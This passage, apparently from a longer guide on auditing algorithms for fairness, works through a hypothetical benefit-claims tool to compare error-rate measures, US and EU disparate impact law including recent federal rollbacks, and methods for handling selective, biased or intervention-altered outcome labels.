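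The choice of gap for the claims tool depends on what sort of errors the claims contain. The false positive rate matters because a review burdens an honest claimant. But if some of the errors are underpayments, missing one leaves a claimant short of money, so the true positive rate matters more for those claims. The auditor should then split Y = 1 into errors in the claimant's favour and errors against the claimant, and report the rates for each. A combined true positive rate gap of zero could hide the fact that the tool is good at finding overpayments in one group and underpayments in the other.

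An error rate also doesn't measure how much harm each error does. Chouldechova offers a simple way to include harm when a high-risk rating adds a fixed penalty. The average difference in punishment between non-reoffenders in two groups is the penalty multiplied by the false positive rate gap. If a review delays payment by 30 days, honest claimants in group B wait on average 30 × 0.208, or about 6 days, longer than those in group A. That gap matters much more if the payment covers rent than if it is a small refund. If the same delay does more damage in one group than in the other, the auditor should say so, because comparing averages treats the delay as equally harmful in both.

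Whichever gap an auditor reports first, the report should also include each group's base rate and predictive values. Readers can then use Chouldechova's identity to see how much of a false positive gap would remain if the system were equally reliable for both groups. If the auditor can get the scores, checking calibration at each score level will show whether people scored at 60% have the predicted outcome 60% of the time in both groups. A tool can produce calibrated scores while ignoring most of what distinguishes one person from another, so it is also worth asking the designer which available features went unused. Hellman thinks that greater accuracy is the most promising way to reduce unequal errors, and that it may involve letting a feature count differently by group. Housing instability, for instance, might predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people.

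The auditor should choose the main measure before computing any gaps. With ten rates to choose from, a vendor looking for equality or a critic looking for a gap can nearly always find a rate that shows it.

Measuring the false positive rate does not commit anyone to equalizing it. As Hedden observes, the best response to an unfair result may be to change how people act on the predictions, or the conditions behind them, rather than the algorithm. An agency with a 20.8-point gap could keep paying flagged claimants while it checks their forms. The gap would stay the same, but an honest claimant would lose much less by being flagged.

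## What disparate impact law asks an audit to show

*Disparate impact* is a legal theory under which a neutral rule can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Unlike *disparate treatment*, it does not require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. In the United States, plaintiffs usually begin with selection rates, the measure fairness theorists tend to like least. Error rates and predictive values enter the case later, if at all.

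The theory comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disqualified Black applicants more often than white applicants, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination. Congress added rules for such cases to Title VII in 1991, and in 2015 the Court accepted similar claims under the Fair Housing Act in a 5–4 decision.

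### Disparity, justification, alternative

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is critical of the theory, describes how a Title VII case proceeds:

1. *Disparity.* The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
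2. *Justification.* The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. *Alternative.* If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact.

Housing cases follow much the same pattern, with a "legitimate, non-discriminatory interest" in place of business necessity.

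The word "causes" affects what an auditor should compare. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other employees were white. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because the workers had to identify the practice that produced the difference. An audit of the claims tool should therefore compare the tool's own flags among the claims it scored. If caseworkers can override a flag, the final list of reviews reflects their decisions as well as the tool's.

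It may be impossible to isolate one feature in a program that combines dozens. Under Title VII, if the plaintiff shows that the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

### The four-fifths rule

Title VII does not specify how large a disparity must be to show disparate impact. In 1978, four federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, the agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact. The four-fifths figure came from a panel of 32 professionals that advised California's employment commission in 1971.

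"Selection" here means getting the good outcome, such as a job. For the benefit claims, the good outcome is avoiding review. The tool leaves 75% of group A's claims and 50% of group B's unreviewed, and 50/75 is 0.67, which is below 0.8. To reach 0.8, the tool would have to leave 60% of group B's claims unreviewed, which means flagging 100 fewer of them.

The result depends on comparing rates of the favorable outcome. Suppose a different tool flagged 2% of group A and 8% of group B, so that 98% and 92% escaped review. The ratio of those shares is 0.94, so the tool would pass comfortably even though it flagged group B four times as often as group A.

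The guidelines do not treat 0.8 as a strict boundary. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few people. US courts have questioned the 80% figure as arbitrary since the 1980s, and many use tests of statistical significance alongside it or in its place.

The ratio also gives very little information about mistakes. The next table compares the claims tool with three invented alternatives. The flawless tool flags only claims that contain errors. The equal-flags tool flags 250 claims in each group, but only 50 of those in group B contain errors. The improved tool finds the same 300 errors in group B as the original but flags 120 correct claims there instead of 200. The equal-flags and improved tools treat group A exactly as the original does.

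| | Claims tool | Flawless tool | Equal-flags tool | Improved tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A not flagged | 75% | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| Group B not flagged | 50% | 60% | 75% | 58% |
| Ratio (B/A) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| False positive rate, group B | 33.3% | 0% | 33.3% | 20% |
| True positive rate, group B | 75% | 100% | 12.5% | 75% |
| Positive predictive value, group B | 60% | 100% | 20% | 71.4% |

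The flawless tool fails the four-fifths rule because group B's claims contain more errors. The equal-flags tool gets a perfect ratio even though it flags as many honest claimants in group B as the original tool does and misses most of the errors in that group's claims. A low ratio is therefore a reason to ask for a justification, but a tool with a high ratio may still make more mistakes about one group.

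### Where error rates come in

At the justification stage, an employer typically offers a *validation study*, which tests whether scores on its selection procedure are related to job performance. The 1978 guidelines also call for checking, where technically feasible, whether the procedure is fair to each group. They describe a procedure as potentially unfair if one group scores lower but does not perform correspondingly worse on the job. This is close to a test of whether the scores are calibrated.

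On this approach, the welfare agency would point to its tool's positive predictive value, which is 60% in both groups. If the value were 60% in group A and 30% in group B, the agency would struggle to justify reviewing group B's claims based on the tool's flags.

A plaintiff could reply by pointing to the gap in false positive rates, but the agency can answer that much of the gap follows from the difference in base rates. The plaintiff would do better to ask whether the tool ignores useful information, as the tool that looked only at a claimant's district did.

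Error rates are probably most useful at the alternative stage. The improved tool finds the same 450 errors across both groups as the original, with 670 reviews instead of 750. It narrows the disparity without finding fewer errors, so a plaintiff would have a strong argument that the agency should adopt it. It does not have to reach 0.8, because the comparison is with the existing practice.

The error rates also show how an alternative achieves its smaller disparity. The agency could reach a ratio of exactly 0.8 by skipping the review of 100 randomly chosen claims from group B's 500 flagged claims. It would then miss about 60 more errors, and group B's true positive rate would fall from 75% to 60%. It would also be treating claimants differently because of their group, which is disparate treatment. The improved tool raises the ratio entirely by reviewing 80 fewer correct claims.

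Real disputes are usually less clear. If the improved tool found 440 errors instead of 450, the parties would have to argue over whether it was "equally effective", and the answer might depend on how they valued the reviews it saved. An auditor can help by reporting the errors found, the number of reviews and both groups' error rates for every version of the tool that the designer tested.

Few American discrimination cases or settlements have depended on a gap in error rates. The clearest regulatory example is the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The commission alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance in its stores for five years. But the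 commission brought the case under its power to stop unfair business practices, and it compared neighbourhoods, not individual customers whose race was known.

### What federal agencies have stopped enforcing

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the order told agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority and directed the Attorney General to repeal or amend the relevant rules for federally funded programs. A president can direct agencies but cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so the legal position in December 2026 differs from one area to the next.

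| Area | Change at federal agencies | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs (Title VII) | The employment commission no longer pursues these cases | The statute, private lawsuits and state enforcement |
| Housing (Fair Housing Act) | The housing department has proposed removing its rules | The 2015 Supreme Court decision, private lawsuits and state enforcement |
| Credit (Equal Credit Opportunity Act) | The consumer finance bureau has changed its rule against the theory | A court challenge to the change, housing law for mortgages, and state law |
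| Federally funded programs (Title VI) | Several departments have deleted their rules | Claims of intentional discrimination, and state law |
| Consumer protection | The Federal Trade Commission has given up such cases | State law |

**Jobs.** DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) stopped investigating complaints based solely on disparate impact on 30 September 2025. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its guidelines were unconstitutional. The Office reads Title VII as requiring only that a practice be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and as presuming that selection procedures are job-related. Under this reading, a plaintiff would also need specific evidence that an alternative was equally effective. If courts agreed, almost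 any tool that predicted better than chance could survive the justification stage, and differences in predictive values would matter much less.

Courts do not have to agree with the opinion. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that it binds only the EEOC and that workers and state agencies can still bring claims. Another firm, Crowell & Moring, expects future challenges to disparate impact theory to use the Justice Department's arguments (*DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026).

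The EEOC plans to remove the four-fifths rule from its guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes a plan to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts, with final action projected for November 2026. The rescission would take effect in January 2027, and the guidelines would still apply until then. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC has said that the change would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines.

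Withdrawing the guidelines would not stop a plaintiff from calculating the ratio, since the disparity requirement is in the statute. Employers may lose more than plaintiffs. The National Law Review article points out that the guidelines gave employers an accepted method for proving that a test was job-related, and that it is uncertain how much weight courts will give that method once the guidelines are gone. The article advises employers to keep their validation records.

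**Housing.** In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed removing its disparate impact regulations and leaving the question to the courts. HUD (2026) said the proposal would not affect anyone's rights or obligations, and that courts no longer owe deference to its interpretation. The proposal was still pending in August, when HUD (2026) issued a supplementary notice that reopened comments for 60 days and added changes to the department's rules for funded programs.

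The department has also tried to limit what states do with its money. American Banker's *Democratic AGs sue HUD over fair housing guidance* reports that 16 state attorneys general sued over guidance that they say threatens $10.7 million in funding. According to the National Law Review, they allege that the guidance bars funded agencies from pursuing disparate impact claims even where state law expressly allows them.

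**Credit.** Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), 91 Fed. Reg. 21620, changed the regulation's disparate impact provisions from 21 July 2026. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on 29 October in federal court in Massachusetts. NCLC, a consumer law group representing the plaintiffs, says in its press release *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) that the rule reverses a longstanding ban on lending practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. Credit plaintiffs have a weaker legal basis for disparate impact claims than workers or tenants, because the Supreme Court has not decided whether the credit statute itself allows such claims.

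Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private plaintiffs have been able to sue under it only for intentional discrimination, so disparate impact depended on agencies' own regulations. The Justice Department deleted its disparate impact provisions on 10 December 2025, with immediate effect. The Transportation Department announced a similar step in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department and the health department followed in July. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* describes the health department's rule.

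This area matters most for the claims tool. A state welfare agency funded by the health department is subject to Title VI, but a claimant who complains of a racial disparity now has little federal disparate impact law to rely on. An auditor who applies the four-fifths rule to benefit claims should say that the rule was written for employers.

Disparities can still help prove intent. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* explains that, under the Supreme Court's *Arlington Heights* framework, a plaintiff can challenge a neutral policy by showing that it was adopted with discriminatory intent and had a disparate impact. If an agency knew that a more accurate tool would spare honest claimants in group B and refused it without a good reason, the audit could be part of the evidence of intent.

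**Consumer protection.** In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission said it would no longer bring disparate impact cases. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency's reasons were that such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.

### State, city and European rules

Many states have their own disparate impact laws. DCI Consulting reports that more states are writing disparate impact into law and that some have formally adopted the 1978 guidelines, so the four-fifths rule may last longer in state law than at the federal level. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to NFHA (2026), a national fair housing group.

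New York City has the most specific rule about what an audit must calculate. Its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to get an independent audit of certain automated hiring and promotion tools and to publish a summary. The main figure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, but the law doesn't set a minimum ratio that a tool must meet. For tools that produce scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate.

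Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, because a disparity can disappear when sex and race are measured separately. Suppose equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men apply, and an employer selects 30% of Black women and white men and 70% of Black men and white women. The selection rate is 50% for each race and each sex, so the ratio is 1 by race and 1 by sex. The ratio for Black women compared with white women is 0.43.

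Like the four-fifths rule, the impact ratio is limited because it does not use true outcomes. The version for scores also compares groups only by how often they score above the median, which may not be the employer's cutoff. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, two groups could be equally likely to score above the median but have very different chances of an interview.

California links testing more directly to liability. Employment regulations in effect since October 2025 cover automated decision systems and treat evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant to a discrimination claim or defence. The quality, scope and results of the test are also relevant, as is the employer's response, so an audit that found a gap and led to no change could count against the employer. Colorado passed a broad law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but in 2025 postponed its start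 to the end of June 2026, so auditors there need to check the text currently in force.

EU law uses the term *indirect discrimination*. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, this occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of a racial or ethnic origin at a "particular disadvantage", unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim. The directive has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Statistics can help establish a disadvantage, but claimants may use other evidence.

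The directive covers social protection, so it would apply to a claims tool run by a European welfare agency. Because the directive requires the tool to be "necessary", alternatives are also part of the agency's justification, whereas in a Title VII case the worker has to show that a better practice exists. Once the European claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the agency has to show that its tool is necessary, which would be difficult if the improved tool were available.

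### The argument over liability

The main argument against disparate impact liability is that it gives employers a reason to equalize results across groups, and the quickest way to do that may be to take race into account. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city wanted to avoid a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city had no strong basis for expecting to be liable. The Office concludes that disparate impact liability pushes employers towards decisions that the Constitution forbids the government to encourage. It also says that nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some protected group.

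HUD objects that a funded organisation may have to pay for an analysis to learn that its results differ by race, and may then be tempted to adjust those results. HUD also considers the usual racial and ethnic categories arbitrary.

The invented tools above give this argument some support. The flawless tool fails the four-fifths rule and the equal-flags tool passes, so an agency that cared only about the ratio would have a reason to choose the worse tool.

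Supporters reply that a disparity is only the start of a case, and an employer with a good justification wins unless there is a better alternative. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court said that Congress wanted to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers to employment", whatever the motive behind them. The majority in the 2015 housing case added that the theory helps uncover unconscious prejudice and disguised hostility. Supporters have in mind practices like the district-based claims tool, which never mentions race and whose designer could deny any bad intent. State attorneys general make a more practical argument, summarised by Orrick (2026), that the existing housing standard gives businesses clarity, deters discrimination and reduces litigation.

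The National Consumer Law Center adds evidence that mortgage lenders deny applicants of color more often than white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. This is a difference in selection rates after adjusting for some differences between applicants. The disparity is a good reason to examine lenders' practices, but it doesn't show how often they reject applicants who would have repaid.

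Much of the disagreement is about how strong a justification the law should require. If any rational purpose is enough, employers have less reason to balance results by race, but the district-based tool might also survive a challenge, since a claimant's district helps predict errors. If employers must prove necessity with a validation study, weak tools are easier to challenge. Some employers might then balance results by race to avoid an expensive study, although they could be sued for that too under *Ricci*.

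## Establishing the true outcome

The calculations so far assumed that the agency knows which of its 2,000 claims contain errors. In practice, auditors rarely know this. Calculating an error rate requires the true outcome for everyone in a group, including the people the system did not flag, but an agency may have no outcome for some people and a wrong one for others. Sometimes the decision also changes the outcome that the tool was meant to predict.

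### When only flagged claims have an outcome

Suppose the agency investigates only the claims the tool flags. It finds errors in 150 of the 250 flagged claims from group A and 300 of the 500 from group B, so the positive predictive value is 60% in both groups. It does not learn how many of the 750 unflagged claims from group A and the 500 unflagged claims from group B contain errors.

The false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN). In group A, the agency knows that FP is 100, but TN could be anything from 0 to 750. If all 750 unflagged claims are correct, the rate is 100/850, or 11.8%. If all 750 contain errors, the 100 wrongly flagged claims are the only correct ones in the group, and the rate is 100/100, or 100%. For group B, the same reasoning gives a range from 200/700, or 28.6%, to 200/200, or 100%.

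| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 11.8% to 100% | 28.6% to 100% |
| True positive rate | 16.7% to 100% | 37.5% to 100% |
| Negative predictive value | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

The false positive rate gap could therefore lie anywhere from −71.4 to +88.2 points. Investigating more flagged claims would not narrow this range much. Statisticians call such a gap *not identified* because even unlimited data of this kind would not determine its value.

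An analyst who drops the uninvestigated claims, or counts them all as correct, will get wrong answers. Dropping them leaves only flagged claims, so the true and false positive rates both come out at 100% in both groups and the gaps disappear. Counting every unflagged claim as correct gives the lowest possible false positive rates and a true positive rate of 100%, as if the tool never missed an error.

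*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) is the standard machine learning reference for this situation. Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, called "verification bias", since the 1980s, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting acute heart disease, points out. Doctors choose whom to send for the definitive test, so accuracy figures based only on tested patients can mislead. Similarly, a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a court cannot observe whether a defendant in jail would have missed a hearing.

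The best remedy for the claims tool is to investigate some unflagged claims at random. If the agency picks a fifth of them, it reviews 150 from group A and 100 from group B. It should find about 10 errors in the group A sample and 20 in the group B sample. Multiplying by five gives 50 missed errors in group A and 100 in group B, which leaves 700 and 400 true negatives. The agency can then fill in the whole table and compute every rate.

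Caseworkers have to choose the unflagged claims at random. If they pick the ones that look suspicious, they will find too many errors, and multiplying by five will exaggerate the number the tool missed. Even a random sample can contain too many or too few errors by chance, which affects the true positive rate more than the false positive rate. If the group A sample contained 15 errors instead of 10, the estimated true positive rate would fall from 75% to 67%, but the false positive rate would rise only from 12.5% to 12.9%.

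About 220 of the 250 extra reviews in the sample would fall on people whose claims are correct. The agency can reduce the burden on them by continuing their payments during the review. Tax authorities impose a similar burden when they audit some returns at random. In lending or bail, however, a random sample would require banks to make loans they expect not to be repaid, or judges to release people they consider dangerous, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

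### Working without a random sample

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called *contraction*, which uses the fact that some officials are stricter than others. Suppose that cases are assigned to judges roughly at random, and that one judge releases 90% of defendants while another releases 70%. The analyst starts with the people the lenient judge released, whose later conduct is on record, and removes those the algorithm rates riskiest until 70% of that judge's original caseload is left. The analyst then compares this group's reoffending rate with that of the defendants the strict judge released.

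Contraction compares an algorithm with human judgement and does not produce a false positive rate. But cases from a decision-maker who leaves few outcomes unobserved can narrow the range in which an error rate must lie. Suppose one caseworker receives 1,000 typical claims from group A and investigates all 250 flagged claims and 650 of the unflagged ones. The caseworker finds errors in 46 of the 650. Only 100 outcomes are missing, so the false positive rate must lie between 12.4% and 14.2%.

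Another approach is to fill in the missing outcomes from similar cases. This assumes that outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that among claims with the same recorded features, the investigated and uninvestigated ones contain errors equally often. It also assumes *overlap*, meaning that every kind of claim has some chance of being investigated. Overlap fails completely when the tool's own cut-off decides which claims are reviewed, because no claim below the cut-off has a known outcome. The approach is more promising with older records, from when caseworkers chose which claims to investigate.

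*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption, because some cases are very easy for people to judge. If every caseworker approves a certain kind of claim without investigating it, the records contain no outcomes for that kind. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) challenges the first assumption, because a judge may act on something that affects the outcome but isn't in the data, such as how a defendant behaved in court. Released and detained defendants with identical recorded data then differ in risk, and an evaluation that ignores this can be misleading.

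Some newer methods allow for such hidden information and give a range when the data can't support a single answer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the trade-off between accuracy and fairness across possible algorithms. It derives partial results for certain ways of scoring mistakes when the human decision-maker knew more than the algorithm does. It gives exact values and methods for measuring their statistical uncertainty when outcomes are missing at random and overlap holds.

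Even a fairly weak assumption can produce a useful bound. Suppose the auditor assumes only that, within each group, unflagged claims are no more likely to contain errors than flagged ones. Since 60% of flagged claims have errors, at most 450 of group A's 750 unflagged claims do, so at least 300 are correct. The false positive rate is then at most 100/400, or 25%. In group B, at least 200 unflagged claims are correct, so the rate is at most 200/400, or 50%. The ranges are now 11.8% to 25% for group A and 28.6% to 50% for group B. They no longer overlap, so group B has the higher rate, by between 3.6 and 38.2 points.

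The assumption means that the tool is no worse than picking claims at random within each group. A bad tool can violate it. In group B, 20% of the claims flagged by the equal-flags tool described earlier contain errors, compared with 47% of the claims it does not flag. An auditor who relies on the assumption should at least check a few unflagged claims.

### Closing a gap on selected data

Selective labels also affect attempts to fix a system. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, proved that when a designer equalizes error rates using only the people whose outcomes are known, the adjusted system can still treat groups unequally in the full population. They call this *residual unfairness*, and proved that under certain conditions the adjusted system disadvantages the same group that the old decisions did.

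Suppose groups A and B each have 200 loan applicants who would repay, 100 with high credit scores and 100 with moderate ones. A bank lent to all 200 in group A, but in group B it lent to the 100 with high scores and only 25 of those with moderate scores. The bank's records therefore contain 200 good borrowers from group A and 125 from group B.

The bank now wants a tool with equal true positive rates. The bank first tries approving every high scorer and 60% of middling scorers in both groups. In the full population, this approves 160 of 200 good applicants in each group, or 80%. But the bank's records are missing most of group B's middling applicants, so the recorded rate is 80% for group A and 92% for group B, which makes the tool appear to favour group B.

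To close this apparent gap, the bank stops approving group B applicants with middling scores. It now approves 100 of the 125 good group B borrowers in its records, or 80%, so equal opportunity appears to hold in the records. But it actually approves only 100 of group B's 200 good applicants, or 50%, compared with 80% in group A. The correction has created a 30-point gap between two equally creditworthy groups.

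Kallus and Zhou give a formula for this. If the two groups' true positive rates match in the selected data, the gap in the full population is the difference between the changes in their rates when the missing people are included. Here group A's rate stays at 80% and group B's falls by 30 points, so the gap is 30 points. They describe the cause as "disparate benefit of the doubt", because the old policy was more willing to accept middling applicants from one group than from the other.

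They also tested the idea on New York police stop-and-frisk records. They trained a model to choose whom to search for weapons and adjusted it so that, among people the police had stopped, it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They then reweighted the stops to match the city's population by race and police precinct.

| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, among those stopped | Estimate for the city |
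|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

Equalizing both error rates instead of one reduced the differences but did not eliminate them. The model targeted 15% of innocent white people and 22% of innocent white Hispanic people in the city, compared with 14% of innocent people in each group among those stopped.

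Reweighting works like multiplying the random sample by five, because each person with an outcome stands in for others who have none. The stand-ins are less convincing here, though. Kallus and Zhou had to assume that, within each precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resembled everyone else on the other features in the data, including the officers' reasons for suspicion. That is hard to believe, since police stopped people for those reasons. Equal rates among people stopped clearly need not hold across the city, but the exact percentages depend on that assumption.

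### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Investigating every claim would give each one a recorded outcome, but the investigators could still make mistakes. If they make more mistakes about one group than another, the gaps the auditor measures between groups will be wrong.

Suppose reviewers wrongly record errors in 50 of group B's 200 false positives, perhaps because they read ambiguous documents less charitably when the claimant has a foreign name. Those 50 claims then count as true positives.

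| Group B | Correct records | Biased records |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 300 | 350 |
| False positives | 200 | 150 |
| False positive rate | 33.3% | 27.3% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 77.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 70% |

Fifty honest claimants now have a false finding against them, but the tool looks better on every measure. Its false positive rate gap falls from 20.8 to 14.8 points. Its flags also appear more reliable in group B than in group A, and the agency could cite this as a reason to review group B more heavily.

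The auditor could not detect the mistake from the biased records alone. The auditor could ask a second team to review a random sample of claims without knowing the claimant's name, the first reviewer's conclusion or whether the tool flagged the claim. If the two teams disagree more often about group B, the auditor has a reason to distrust the original labels.

In criminal justice, the usual label is an arrest, though the event of interest is a crime. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, asked how many unrecorded crimes would change an audit's conclusions. They cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although police arrest Black Americans for drug offences at more than twice the rate of white Americans. The limited evidence on violent crime suggests that unequal policing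 is not a major factor in arrests.

Their main analysis assumes that the arrest records are wrong only for white defendants who reoffended without being arrested. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the share of defendants with a new arrest was 12 points lower for white defendants than for Black defendants. If both groups reoffended at the same rate, about 294 of the 2,454 white defendants must have reoffended without being arrested. The corrected false positive rate for white defendants would be 4.6% if COMPAS had rated all 294 as high risk, because most of its apparent false positives would have been correct, and 29.2% if it had rated them all as low risk. Both figures are well below the 44.8% for Black defendants, so the gap would remain even if the two groups reoffended at the same rate.

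The finding in COMPAS's favour is more fragile. Fogliato and colleagues found that the scores passed a standard test of calibration by race, but that 20 unrecorded white reoffenders, all with a score of 8, would be enough to make them fail. With a cap on how many could share a score, it would take 30. In Pennsylvania sentencing data, by contrast, a score the researchers built appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk, but this could be false if 6.9% of white reoffenders had avoided arrest. These figures are worst cases, because the method assumes the unrecorded reoffenders are wherever they would most weaken the conclusion. Better evidence about who avoids arrest would narrow the range of possible results.

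A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a widely used American program that picks patients for extra medical help. The program predicted health care costs, which looked like a good measure of need by some tests of accuracy. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of extra-help recipients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who used cost as the true outcome could easily have missed the problem.

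Models can learn such mistakes too. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data of existing data sets, but left the test data unchanged. The table shows the resulting gaps in true positive rates, calculated as the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's.

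| Data set and groups | No labels changed | 20% changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 8 points | 21 points | 55 points |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1 point | 9 points | 48 points |
| Employment, white people and others | 5 points | 5 points | 9 points |

The damage was generally greatest where other features made it easy to infer a person's group, because a model could then learn to treat that group differently. In most of the data sets, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training had much less effect than mislabelling its members. The experiment could measure these gaps only because the test labels did not contain the added bias. In a real audit, the test labels usually come from the same process as the training labels, so predictions that reproduce the reviewers' prejudice are counted as correct.

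### When the decision changes the outcome

Some tools predict an event that officials then try to prevent. If they succeed, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a school that predicts which pupils will fail an exam and offers them tutoring. Anyone who gets a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend.

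Suppose there are 100 boys and 100 girls, and 40 of each would fail without help. A perfect tool flags exactly those 80 pupils. Twenty of the flagged boys get a tutor and pass. In the records, 80 boys passed and 20 of them had been flagged, so the boys' false positive rate is 25%. The girls' rate is zero. The tool seems unfair to boys, though it correctly predicted who would fail without help, and only boys were tutored.

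Coston and colleagues propose measuring errors against the outcome that would have occurred without the intervention, written Y⁰. The *counterfactual false positive rate*, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = 0), is the share of people the tool flagged among those who would have been fine without the intervention. The counterfactual true positive rate and predictive value likewise replace Y with Y⁰. In the school example, the counterfactual false positive rate is zero for both sexes.

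The claims agency can avoid the problem by defining Y as an error in the form the claimant originally submitted, which no later review can change. If it instead defined Y as an overpayment still outstanding at the end of the year, and reviewers corrected every error they found, every flagged claim would count as a false positive. The measured false positive rates would be 26.3% in group A and 55.6% in group B.

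Where an intervention changes the outcome, the auditor has to estimate Y⁰ for the people who received it. Coston and colleagues do this with two models. One, fitted to people who did not receive the intervention, predicts the outcome without it from a person's recorded features. The other predicts who receives the intervention. The method assigns each person their predicted risk. For people who did not receive the intervention, it then adds the actual outcome minus the predicted risk, divided by the probability of not receiving it. Suppose a pupil has a 30% predicted risk of failing and a 25% chance of not having a tutor. The pupil is assigned 0.3 if tutored. If untutored, the pupil is assigned 0.3 + 0.7/0.25 = 3.1 after failing and 0.3 − 0.3/0.25 = −0.9 after passing. These values aren't meaningful for a single pupil, but their average over many pupils estimates the share who would fail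 without a tutor. The method is *doubly robust*, meaning that it can give the right answer even if one of the two models is wrong.

It rests on three assumptions:

- *Consistency*: the recorded outcome is the one that follows from the decision each person received, and decisions about one person do not affect another's outcome.
- *Exchangeability*: the data include everything that influences both the decision and the outcome without intervention.
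- *Positivity*: everyone had some chance of going without the intervention.

Exchangeability and positivity are similar to the missing-at-random and overlap assumptions, and they can fail for the same reasons. If a teacher gives tutors to pupils with unrecorded troubles at home, estimating everyone's risk from the untutored pupils will give too low a figure, and this error cannot be detected from the data.

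Coston and colleagues applied the counterfactual method to more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They compared a conventional model with one that predicted whether a family would be reported again within six months if nobody investigated. The second model looked poorly calibrated by race when judged by recorded outcomes, because the county had investigated Black families more often and investigations reduced the risk. Under the counterfactual method, it was well calibrated for both races. If the county had investigated half of the calls, the conventional model would have selected just over half of the cases in which the county later placed a child outside the home, compared with 73% for the second model.

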